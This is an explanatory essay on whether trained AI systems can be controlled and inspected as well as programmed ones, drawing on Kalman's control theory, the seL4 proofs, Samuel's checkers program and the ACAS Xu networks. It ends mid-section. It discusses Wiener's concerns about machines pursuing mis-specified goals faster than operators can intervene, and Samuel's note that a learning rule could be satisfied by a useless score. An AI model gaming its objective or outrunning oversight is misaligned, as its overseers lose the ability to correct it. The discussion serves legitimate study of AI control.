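# Whether trained AI systems can be as controllable and observable as programmed ones

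## What controllable, observable, programmed and trained mean

A programmed system, such as payroll software, is a computer system whose behaviour follows from instructions that people wrote to produce that behaviour. A trained system, like most of what people now call AI, gets its behaviour from numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted to fit data or to earn rewards. The question of whether people can steer a trained system, and see what goes on inside it, as well as they can with a programmed one is almost as old as the digital computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher may still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with the ordinary use of a computer for calculation, where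 the aim is "to have a clear mental picture of the state of the machine" at each moment, and added that people achieve this only with a struggle.

The contrast is therefore one of degree, because the teacher can still predict to some extent and the programmer has to work for the clear picture. Describing how large the difference is requires terms for what people can do to a system and what they can find out about it. Control engineers supplied two such terms, controllability and observability, about ten years after Turing wrote.

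### Programming and training

In Turing's account, programming a machine to do something means giving it a table of instructions that will make it do that thing. One of his sample instructions makes the machine go next to the instruction in position 6707 if memory position 4505 holds a zero, and otherwise carry on. Someone chose each instruction for a reason, and when the result is wrong, someone can look for the instruction responsible. Today, according to the essay *AI Is Not Software* (2024), developers decide what they want, write source code, and write unit tests, which run parts of the program on cases picked in advance and compare the results with the expected ones. If a test fails, the developers change the source and rebuild the program.

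Turing proposed teaching a machine because writing out all the instructions looked too slow. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, might in fifty years produce a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation, if none of their work had to be discarded. His alternative was to program a much simpler "child machine" and educate it.

Most training today works on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers representing the input into numbers representing the output. In each of its many layers, it multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. The training program feeds in an example and measures the error, which is how far the output is from the wanted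 one. For every weight, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps with the next example.

A network with one weight, y = wx, shows the arithmetic of training. It starts with w = 1, and its only training example pairs the input x = 2 with the target output 6. The output is 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2x(wx − 6) = −16, so raising w lowers the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w gives w = 1.8 and an output of 3.6. The next step gives w = 2.28 and an output of 4.56, and further steps bring w towards 3, a value nobody typed in. In a large network the same procedure sets billions of weights together, and no person has chosen or even looked at most of them.

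A language model is a network that has learned in this way from text, with the next word as the desired output. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares its weights to knobs that the error signal turns, each by some amount in some direction. Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions and works through hard problems in steps. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, is also the usual way to correct a model's behavior. *AI Is Not Software* points out that when developers dislike what a model does, they fine-tune it or reword the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. They do not go back to the training data and the training algorithm, which are the nearest thing the model has to source code.

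Developers choose the shape of the network, the data and the measure of error or reward, but not the mechanism by which the finished network arrives at its answers. Turing noted that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments conveys roughly no more information than the number of them given, which is one reason why rewards in particular leave so much open. A pupil learning a poem this way would have to guess the text and be punished for every wrong guess. Turing also wanted "unemotional" channels, through which the machine could take orders in some language. Written instructions to a language model are a channel of that kind, though the model's response to them also comes from training.

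Some readers who commented under *AI Is Not Software* objected to its title. One argued that the weights are data and ordinary code still has to multiply them, so an AI system is software, but some usual expectations do not apply to it, such as the expectation that a programmer can patch a faulty function. That seems right, and Turing had already addressed a similar puzzle about how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react. His answer was that learning changes only some of the rules, and those are only temporarily valid. In a neural network, people wrote the permanent rules for multiplying and adding, while learning changes the weights, which determine nearly everything of interest in the network's behaviour.

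One product can contain both programmed and trained components. Another commenter described self-driving cars in which hand-written code monitors several trained components and brakes, or switches to a safer policy, when their measured confidence drops. Control over the whole system then depends partly on code that people can read and partly on how well the measured confidence predicts error.

Most trained systems stop changing when training ends. The developer fixes the weights, so an inspector who examines them today sees the same weights that will run tomorrow. A self-developing system keeps changing its own behaviour, by learning further or by rewriting its own code, so an inspection of it can go out of date. Such systems are attractive because they could be open-ended, which means they could keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Turing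 described something close to this. He compared an idea put into an ordinary machine to a hammer striking a piano string, whose note then dies away. In an atomic pile above a certain size, one incoming neutron starts a disturbance that grows until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether anyone could make a machine "supercritical" in the same way, so that a single idea would lead it to a whole theory.

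### Controllability and observability

The engineer Rudolf Kalman gave "controllable" and "observable" their exact meanings. Rutgers University's lecture notes, *Controllability and Observability*, date both concepts to 1960. Both depend on the idea of a system's state, which Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defines as the smallest set of numbers one must know at a given moment to predict the system's later behaviour. Inputs are the quantities people can change, such as the position of a car's accelerator, and outputs are the quantities they can measure directly, such as the car's speed.

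The theory is simplest for linear systems that move in steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here the state x(t) is a list of n numbers at step t, u(t) is the input and y(t) is the output. The matrix A determines how the state changes without input, B determines where the input enters, and C determines what the instruments measure.

The system is controllable if inputs can take it from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time. Gilbert (1963) quotes Kalman's definition in this form. *On the General Theory of Control Systems* requires only that inputs can bring every state to zero, but for the systems above the two requirements are equivalent whenever A is invertible, meaning that one can calculate the previous state from the present one. The system is observable if one can work out its state from a finite record of its inputs and outputs.

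The matrices determine both properties, so checking them requires no experiment. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives a rank test for each, originally for continuous-time systems. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, which equals the number among its rows.

Controllable: the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n.

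Observable: the matrix with rows C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

The first test works because an input given now shifts the state along B, one given a step ago has by now shifted it along AB, one from two steps ago along A²B, and so on. If these directions span all n dimensions, a suitable sequence of inputs can reach any state. If they don't, taking more steps doesn't help, because once a step adds no new direction, no later step does. The second test works because, with no input, the successive outputs are Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on, where x is the starting state. If these give n independent equations, they determine the n unknown components of x.

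For example, the state of a cart on a straight track is its position and velocity. At each step the velocity is added to the position, so A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The operator can push the cart, which changes its velocity, and can measure its position, so B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 0). The product AB is (1, 1), which is not a multiple of B, so the controllability matrix has rank 2. The product CA is also (1, 1), which is not a multiple of C, so the observability matrix has rank 2. The operator can move the cart from rest at 0 to rest at 10 by applying an input of 10 and then one of −10, and can find the velocity by subtracting one position reading from the next.

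If a speedometer replaces the position sensor, C becomes (0, 1). The product CA is also (0, 1), so the rank falls to 1 and position is unobservable. A cart that starts at 0 and one that starts at 1,000 produce identical readings forever. If instead the position sensor stays and the input shifts only the position, B becomes (1, 0). AB is also (1, 0), so velocity is uncontrollable. The operator can still put the cart at any position at the next step, but cannot stop any initial drift and has to keep correcting for it.

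The cart is the same throughout. What changes is the access that people have to it, and for this reason the bare question whether a neural network is controllable has no answer until someone says which inputs count. A user can change a prompt. A developer can change the weights too. (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey work that treats language models as dynamical systems to which Kalman's notions might apply.)

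Kalman's main result of 1963 was that feeding inputs into a linear system and recording its outputs identifies only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable, however long the experiment lasts. He also found that when a system's rules vary with time, a stable system and an unstable one can produce identical responses.

A system can pass these tests and still be hard to control or observe in practice. If the push on the cart were a millionth as strong, the rank would still be 2, but the operator would need enormous inputs. The tests also ignore measurement noise and how much time the operator has. Kalman did consider inputs with a maximum size. With that limit, an unstable system can have states from which no permitted input brings it back.

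Digital computers and neural networks are nonlinear, and Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about nonlinear problems of this kind. But the ideas do carry over to machines with a finite number of states, and Kalman remarked that a theorem by E. F. Moore about such machines dealt with the same abstract facts. Turing's paper describes a simple example, a wheel that clicks through three positions, one per second, with a lever that can hold it still and a lamp that lights in only one position. Someone working the lever can bring the wheel to any position by letting it turn and then stopping it. They can also work out the position from the lamp, but only by letting the wheel turn until the lamp comes on. While the lever holds the wheel in one of the two dark positions, the lamp doesn't show which. The Manchester computer of 1950 was the same kind of machine, with about 2 to the power of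 165,000 states instead of three.

### Reading a state and understanding it

By Kalman's standard, a neural network on its developer's own computer is fully observable. The developer can copy every weight and every activation (the intermediate numbers the network calculates on the way to an answer) without having to infer them from outputs. People outside the company may see only the text the model returns, so observability, like controllability, depends on a person's access to the model.

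A state or mechanism is legible if a person can tell what it means. A system can be controllable and observable without being legible, as the cart shows. If we replace position p and velocity v with r = 3p + 2v and s = p + v, we can still recover the original values, since p = r − 2s and v = 3s − r. The matrices become A = [[−2, 9], [−1, 4]], B = (2, 1) and C = (1, −2), the cart responds to every push exactly as before, and both ranks are still 2. But someone who received only the new matrices and a printout of r and s would have trouble seeing a cart in them. Kalman proved that controllability and observability do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but legibility depends on it heavily. Programmers usually choose variables that mean something and name them, while training sets the weights to whatever reduces the error.

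Trott describes the resulting gap as one between levels. People know in general terms what a language model's components do, and they know the exact arithmetic for any particular input, but without further research they do not know which behaviours a given component serves. Trott contrasts this with a toaster oven, which somebody somewhere understands. He reports that a reviewer of one of his manuscripts saw no need for more research on how language models handle the meanings of words, because the field already more or less knew. The reviewer was right about the arithmetic, but knowing it does not mean that anybody can say in advance which abilities a model will pick up in learning to predict text, or identify the weights that produce a given ability.

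Programmed systems aren't guaranteed to be legible either. Old code can stay in use after everyone who understood it is gone, and variable names may be misleading. Any comparison with trained systems has to account for how legible programmed systems are in practice.

### The best and the worst of ordinary software

Programmers check their work mainly by testing and verification. Testing runs the program on a sample of inputs. Verification proves that the program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do, on every input the specification allows. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them, while a proof can cover them all.

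The best-known large verification is of seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code meets its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, the notation closest to the processor's instructions. A computer program checked the proof, which is 200,000 lines long.

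The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. At the top, an abstract specification defines the effect of every request a program can make, but not how the kernel produces it. Below that, a more detailed version, which a tool translated from a working prototype, contains the data structures and algorithms. At the bottom is the C code. Klein and colleagues proved that each lower level refines the one above it, meaning that for every step the lower description can take, the upper one allows a matching step, after which their states still correspond. The correspondence therefore holds throughout every run. The model lets user programs do anything, so the result covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. Under the stated assumptions, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop.

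Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into seL4 itself. Most of the labour in the first stage went into invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that every reference points to an object of the right type. The team proved more than 150 of them. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered 16 defects before verification of the C code began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

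The proof holds only if its assumptions do. In 2009 it assumed that the compiler (the program that turns C into processor instructions), the assembly code, the code that starts the machine, and the hardware were all correct. The project's current list of assumptions, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, omits the compiler for some processors, where a further check covers the compiled code. It still includes about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. According to the list, the proof of confidentiality also leaves out timing channels, through which a program can learn secrets from how long operations take. Klein and colleagues concede that the proof cannot show that the specification describes what users want, but they argue that the specification is a third of the length of the code and much easier to reason about, and that whole classes of error are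 gone.

Such proofs have since become easier to produce. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging protocol Signal in four weeks, though Libnanews' *Signal* notes that people must still trust some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. Someone must also specify how a program should behave before it can be proved to do so, as Metz points out for ordinary applications in *Cyber Defence*. This is harder for language models. *AI Is Not Software* observes that new models come without a specification of what they should and should not do, and nobody has a formal definition of a helpful answer from which a proof could start.

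Very little software has been formally verified as seL4 was, and unverified software can fail badly, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. According to an order of the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight's automated order router sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions, as City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reported, and lost more than $460 million.

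This happened because a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's servers and no other technician checked, Feldman writes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The old code on that server had once stopped sending orders when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had since moved the feature that did this and had not retested the code. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) records that the firm ignored dozens of error messages before the flood of orders began.

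People wrote every instruction in that router, and anyone at Knight with access could have read them. The staff still did not find the cause or stop the router in time to prevent the loss. The SEC (2013) blamed inadequate safeguards and a failure to review how well Knight's controls worked. The law firm WilmerHale's note on the case, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, lists several controls, including a means of halting a system when it behaves abnormally. Such a control can work even if nobody understands the fault, and it would work as well for a trained system as for a programmed one.

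### Rice's theorem

A theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out a tool that could correctly report, for any program, whether it is safe. The theorem covers every property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it ever prints the word "sell". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints "sell". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops. Running the checker on the new program would therefore show whether P stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P. The same construction works for any other property of the kind Rice described.

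The theorem does not distinguish between written and trained programs, so it cannot by itself be a reason to trust one kind more than the other. It rules out a single method for all programs, but a proof about a particular program may still be possible. Klein and colleagues, for example, proved that every call to the seL4 kernel terminates. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that may sometimes answer "don't know", and it concerns only programs with unlimited memory. A network with fixed weights and a fixed-size input performs a fixed number of operations and stops, so in principle one could settle any question about its outputs by trying every input. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, that means about 10 to the power of 1,888 pictures. That is too many to try, but cleverer methods of proof can sometimes avoid the search.

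Unlike most trained systems, seL4 was designed with a proof in mind. Its developers kept interrupts switched off for most of the time that the kernel runs, limited it to a single processor, and made 54 changes to the C code to help the proof. This slowed the kernel only slightly. A message between programs took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code, although the fast version of seL4's message code was not yet part of the verified kernel. The training cycle described above includes no changes made to help a proof. It adjusts each weight to reduce the error, so ease of proof has no effect on training unless the developers build it into the measure of error or the shape of the network.

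## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute with Wiener

Some trained systems are small enough for one person to read in full. An early example is the checkers program that Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote during the 1950s. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that the program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better than he did. The next year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener used IBM's checkers machines to argue that people were losing effective control of what they built, and Samuel published a refutation a few months later. Because Samuel had complete access to the program, the case shows how much control and understanding such access gives.

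### How the program learned

To choose a move, the program listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, its own next moves, and so on. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, continued while captures were pending, and never went beyond 20 moves. It scored each position where it stopped, then worked back to the present position. At each step back, it kept the highest score among the continuations if it was the program's turn and the lowest if it was the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent would choose whatever was worst for the program. The score that reached the present position was that position's backed-up score, and the program played the move that led to it.

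The score itself was a weighted sum, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

score = piece advantage + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a number that describes one feature of the board, such as how many squares a side can move to or how many kings it has in the centre. Each c is a coefficient that determines how much the feature counts. Samuel listed 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time and held 22 in reserve. He kept piece advantage separate and did not let the program change it, because it defined the task. If he had reversed its sign, he noted, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at that game.

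The program had to find the other coefficients itself. A backed-up score takes account of what may happen several moves later, so it is usually a better guide than a score computed directly from the board. Samuel therefore had the program adjust its coefficients to bring the direct score closer to the backed-up one. At each turn, it subtracted the score it had saved for the previous turn's position from the backed-up score of the present position. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the earlier position had probably been better than its score, so the features that had raised the score should have had more weight and those that had lowered it less.

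The program made this change indirectly. For each feature it kept a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that recorded how consistently the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta. After each turn it calculated

new C = old C + (s − old C)/N

where s is 1 if the two signs agreed and −1 if they did not. N started at 16 and rose in steps to 256 as the feature gained experience, so later turns moved the correlation less. The feature with the largest correlation then received a fixed maximum coefficient, and the others received smaller powers of 2. In the list that Samuel printed after 42 games, the exponents are roughly proportional to the correlations. The leading feature had a correlation of 0.45 and a coefficient of size 2¹⁸, while one with a correlation of 0.10 had a coefficient of size 2⁴.

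A reduced version with two features and a maximum coefficient of 2² = 4 shows a single update. Suppose that the pieces are even, that centre control has a correlation of 0.40 and therefore the coefficient 4, and that mobility has a correlation of 0.20 and the coefficient 2¹ = 2. On the board, mobility is +4 and centre control is −1, so the score is 2 × 4 + 4 × (−1) = 4. One turn later the search returns a backed-up score of 11, which makes delta +7. Mobility had contributed positively, in agreement with delta, and centre control negatively. With N = 16 the new correlations are:

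mobility: 0.20 + (1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.25

centre control: 0.40 + (−1 − 0.40)/16 = 0.3125

Centre control still has the larger correlation and keeps its coefficient of 4. The exponent for mobility becomes 2 × 0.25/0.3125 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, so mobility's coefficient rises from 2 to 4. The earlier position would now score 4 × 4 + 4 × (−1) = 12, much closer to 11 than before.

After every move the program also put a mark against the feature with the lowest correlation. A feature with eight marks moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top of the list replaced it. The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha, which learned during the game, and Beta, which did not. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's coefficients. After three losses, Alpha's leading coefficient was set to zero, a drastic change meant to dislodge it from a set of coefficients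 that no small adjustment could improve.

In the first 28 games the learning was erratic. At least 20 different features had the largest coefficient at some point, and two of them lost the top place and later regained it with their signs reversed. Amateurs who played the program around the middle of this series agreed that it was tricky but beatable. Samuel then made several changes, including replacing features a quarter as often. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first 28. Samuel warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped the program from copying coefficients to Beta for some of the games.

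### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many concluded from this belief that a machine must always remain open to human interference. Wiener conceded that people might eventually understand the elements of any machine's behaviour. But he argued that because machines work much faster than humans can think, this understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, too late to be useful.

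Wiener cited checkers machines as evidence that learning makes this problem worse. He wrote that they could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play, a little longer than Samuel's own figure, and so were no longer under their maker's "completely effective control". People who had played them said they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted the parts of their strategy. Wiener thought such automation prevents the designer from effectively understanding many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

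Wiener argued that the power to intervene would not be enough, and he drew an analogy with two medical conditions. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because he gets no reliable sense of his body's position. The operator of a fast machine may likewise have a working off switch but learn too late that he needs to use it. In Kalman's terms, this operator lacks observability rather than controllability. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

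Wiener also worried that people might give a machine the wrong goal. A machine that learned to conduct a war would have to practise on war games, and if the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started should be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. He also compared intelligent machines to slaves. A slave owner wants slaves to be intelligent so that they can help, and also wants them to obey, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had dominated less intelligent Roman masters.

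Samuel's reply, *A Refutation*, appeared in *Science* on September 16, 1960, four months after the journal published Wiener's article. In the extract reproduced on Today in Science History's page *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. To think otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

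Samuel was defending almost word for word the belief that Wiener had set out to reject, but the two men were answering different questions. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and it is largely right for his own program. He wrote the learning rule and the list of features, which determined the coefficients together with the games played. Wiener's claim is about what the maker can foresee and correct in time, so his example of a bottle factory that ruins its owner doesn't require the factory to have a will of its own. People can be surprised by a result that follows strictly from rules they wrote, as they usually are by the answer to a long multiplication.

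Samuel still disagreed with Wiener twenty years later. In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later attitude to automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears behind it as largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's view from the early 1950s, that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity embodied in them and not from an independent will. This view narrows the dispute more than Samuel seems to have noticed, because the factory owner's mistake is an example of human stupidity embodied in a machine. They would still disagree about whether people would catch such mistakes in time.

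### Predicting, reading and stopping the program

People can have some control over a machine by predicting what it will do, examining its mechanism, or stopping it. Samuel's ability to control his program differed greatly among these three methods.

Samuel had little hope of predicting the program's moves by hand. It took 7.5 milliseconds to score a position with 16 features and had about 30 seconds per move, so it could score at most 4,000 positions. A person scoring one position a minute would have needed nearly three days without a break to work out a single move. In practice, Samuel had to run the program to learn what it would do. Wiener was therefore right that Samuel lacked completely effective control over its play. Wiener was also right that the weights were new, since Samuel had not known what they should be.

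Beating Samuel was a modest achievement, however. Samuel admitted in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that he was "not a very good checker player". He also recorded that the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played by mail against an improved version of the program in 1965, though Hellman drew a hurried game over the board.

Opponents could also roughly predict the program by learning its weaknesses. Experienced players pointed out that it had no sustained strategy, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Samuel later replaced the weighted sum with tables that scored groups of features together, hoping for much stronger play. But in his draft epilogue to the project, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he recalled that even players below master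 strength discovered the new version's limits and led it into positions it played very badly. He had the whole program in front of him but did not see at the time how to fix this. These opponents could predict the program well enough to beat it, though only to some extent, as Turing had expected of a learning machine's teacher.

The 1959 program was easier to read than to predict. Its learning routines took up only 650 instructions, and every coefficient belonged to a feature that Samuel had defined. In this respect, the program was easier to understand than human experts. Samuel consulted some of the best checkers players in the world and found most of them quite unable to put their knowledge into words.

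But the coefficients showed only how much each feature counted in general. A particular move also depended on all the positions in the search, so the coefficients did not explain it. Some features had little to do with anything checkers players talk about. One, which Samuel found more or less by accident, measured how the pieces were spread around a diagonal of the board. After 42 games, six of the 12 leading features were combinations, such as a yes-or-no test of mobility and centre control together.

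Samuel himself could badly misread his program's play, as one famous game shows. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM promoted as one of the country's best. In his published notes on the game, Samuel described the program's 25th move as a masterstroke that made victory certain. Jonathan Schaeffer checked the game in the 1990s with Chinook, a far stronger checkers program, and found that the move was a blunder, according to his account reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. The move weakened the program's back row and gave Nealey a chance to draw, which he missed on his next move. Nealey also misread the game, writing that the machine had played a perfect ending.

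Wiener had warned that people might understand a machine's behaviour only long after the event, and in this case it took more than thirty years. Samuel did not know checkers well enough to see that the move threw away a win, and printing every number the program used to choose it would not have shown him. Only a better player could have told him, and in 1962 he evidently had no such player available to check the move.

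Stopping the program, by contrast, was easy because it waited after every move for an operator to enter the opponent's reply with switches or punched cards. When the learning went wrong, Samuel could restore an earlier set of coefficients. Hand-written routines listed the legal moves and the coefficients only ranked them, so if those routines were correct, learning could not have led the program to make an illegal move.

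Samuel's program does not test Wiener's comparison with ataxia, because it waits for a reply after each move. The danger Wiener described arises when a machine keeps acting in the world while its operators are still trying to understand it. Knight Capital's trading router fits that description much better, and it did not learn. Nothing in the bottle factory has to learn either. Speed and poor information can cause operators to lose control of a programmed system as easily as a trained one.

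A footnote in Samuel's own 1959 paper gives more support to Wiener's warning about purposes. The learning rule made the score of a position agree with the score after looking ahead. Samuel saw that a program could satisfy this rule perfectly with a useless score, such as the number of squares on the checkerboard, which never changes. The rule was only an imitation of the purpose he had in mind. He prevented the failure by forcing the program to count its piece advantage. He could do this because he understood the learning rule well enough to see the loophole, and because checkers had a simple measure of success that he already knew should raise the score.

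The program offers no support for the claim that intelligence and subservience conflict. As it became a better player, it pursued the goal Samuel had fixed exactly as before. Samuel was right that his machine, unlike Wiener's Greek slave, had no wishes of its own to set against its master's. But the program could only choose among legal moves in a board game, so its obedience is weak evidence about machines with more freedom of action. Wiener seems to have regarded the game between maker and machine as a genuine contest. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface he dated August 1963, he introduced Samuel's program by name and asked whether a creator can play a significant game against his creature, as God does with the Devil in the Book of Job.

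The program was readable because Samuel had written its features himself, but this also limited it, since it could not invent others. He reported in 1967 that its learning had soon approached a plateau because his list of features was inadequate, and that he had made no progress in getting the program to generate its own. In 1959 he had mentioned an alternative, a randomly connected network that would learn through reward and punishment and might lead to general-purpose learning machines. He chose a more organised design because it was much more efficient and he could build it with the computers of the day, although it had to be reprogrammed for every new task.

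## Aircraft collision avoidance as a table and as a trained network

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It exists both as a table of numbers, which a computer calculated from a written model of aircraft encounters, and as networks trained to imitate the table, so a trained system can be compared with one that people specified for the same job. Each network has about 13,000 weights, and nobody chose a meaning for any of them, whereas Samuel could say what each of his program's 16 features measured. Engineers have still proved facts about these networks that hold for every input in a chosen range.

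### How the table is made

The table contains a score for every piece of advice in every situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a situation by seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, the direction it is heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The five possible pieces of advice are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second).

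The designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities. They attach large costs to collisions and smaller ones to disruptive alerts. In the standard form of such a model, the score Q of taking action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty, and P is the probability that s′ comes next. The maximum is the score of the best action available in s′. Dynamic programming solves these equations by working backwards from the end of the encounter, much as Samuel's program worked back from the positions where its search stopped.

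In flight, the computer finds the grid point nearest to the current situation and picks the advice with the highest score. Radar and other sensors are imprecise, so ACAS Xu first uses a version of the Kalman filter to produce several possible situations with a weight for each. It then takes a weighted average of the scores across these situations, so it has to store the scores and not only the best advice.

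People wrote the model and the penalties that determine the table's 600 million scores, and they can change one entry without affecting any other. The table still isn't programmed quite the way payroll software is, because nobody typed in the scores themselves.

### Compressing the table into networks

Dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The designers dropped grid points in regions where the scores vary smoothly, which made the table 180 times smaller, but it still took up more than 2 gigabytes. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that a version for existing equipment should take up less than 120 megabytes.

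The researchers first tried decision trees, which sort situations by comparing values with a series of thresholds. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table at more than 6% of the grid points. A neural network with about 600,000 weights took up only 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table at 2.02% of the points, or about 2.4 million of the 120 million.

Ordinary squared error worked poorly for this training because the best and second-best scores are often close together, so a tiny error can reverse their order and change the advice. Julian and colleagues increased the penalty whenever the network scored the best advice too low or any other advice too high. The network then kept 90–94% of the table's turning advice, up from 72–74% with the ordinary error.

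The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce its advice. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Only one of them runs at a time. Each takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and produces five scores. The version that researchers use as a benchmark has six hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 50 units each, a shape that *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also gives. That makes 300 units and 13,305 weights per network, if one counts the constant that each unit adds to its sum. At four bytes per weight, all 45 networks fit into 2.4 megabytes. (The networks in the 2018 paper have 45 units per layer and are slightly smaller.)

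In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks had a near-collision rate of 1.85 per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. Much of the problem came from a penalty that the table applies in some situations but not in neighbouring ones. A network fits such jumps badly because it is a continuous function. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used a hand-written formula to apply it to the network's output. After one more change, the rate fell to 1.45. If every encounter counts equally, that is 1,451 near collisions compared with the table's 1,472, a difference that could be due to chance. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7%.

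The last change was needed because the networks had partly lost one of the table's means of control. Designers tune ACAS Xu with "online costs", which adjust the scores after the table is finished. One of these discourages the system from ending a strong turn too early. When Julian and colleagues applied it to the table, it enlarged the region of strong alerts, but it had much less effect on the networks. The modified error had widened the gap between the best score and the next, so the same adjustment no longer changed which score was highest. The researchers had to retrain the networks on the advice that the table gives once the online costs are included.

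Editing the network directly would not have been a good substitute. When Julian and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero to save time, the advice changed in scattered places across the input range, because a weight in an early layer can affect every output. By their measures, the networks perform about as well as the table, but they are harder to adjust.

Researchers are still looking for ways to save memory without losing the table's advantages. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the tables as graphs of yes-or-no questions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid system that divides the situations into boxes. A verification program checks whether all the advice the network can give in each box agrees with the table. The system can use the network in the boxes that pass and keep the table for the rest.

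### Proving a bound on a small network

Simulating millions of encounters tests the networks only on those encounters. To prove a property for every input, a verifier has to handle whole ranges of inputs at once. The ACAS Xu networks make this easier because each unit uses the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is "on" if the number passed to ReLU is positive and "off" otherwise.

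A network with two inputs and two units shows how such a proof works:

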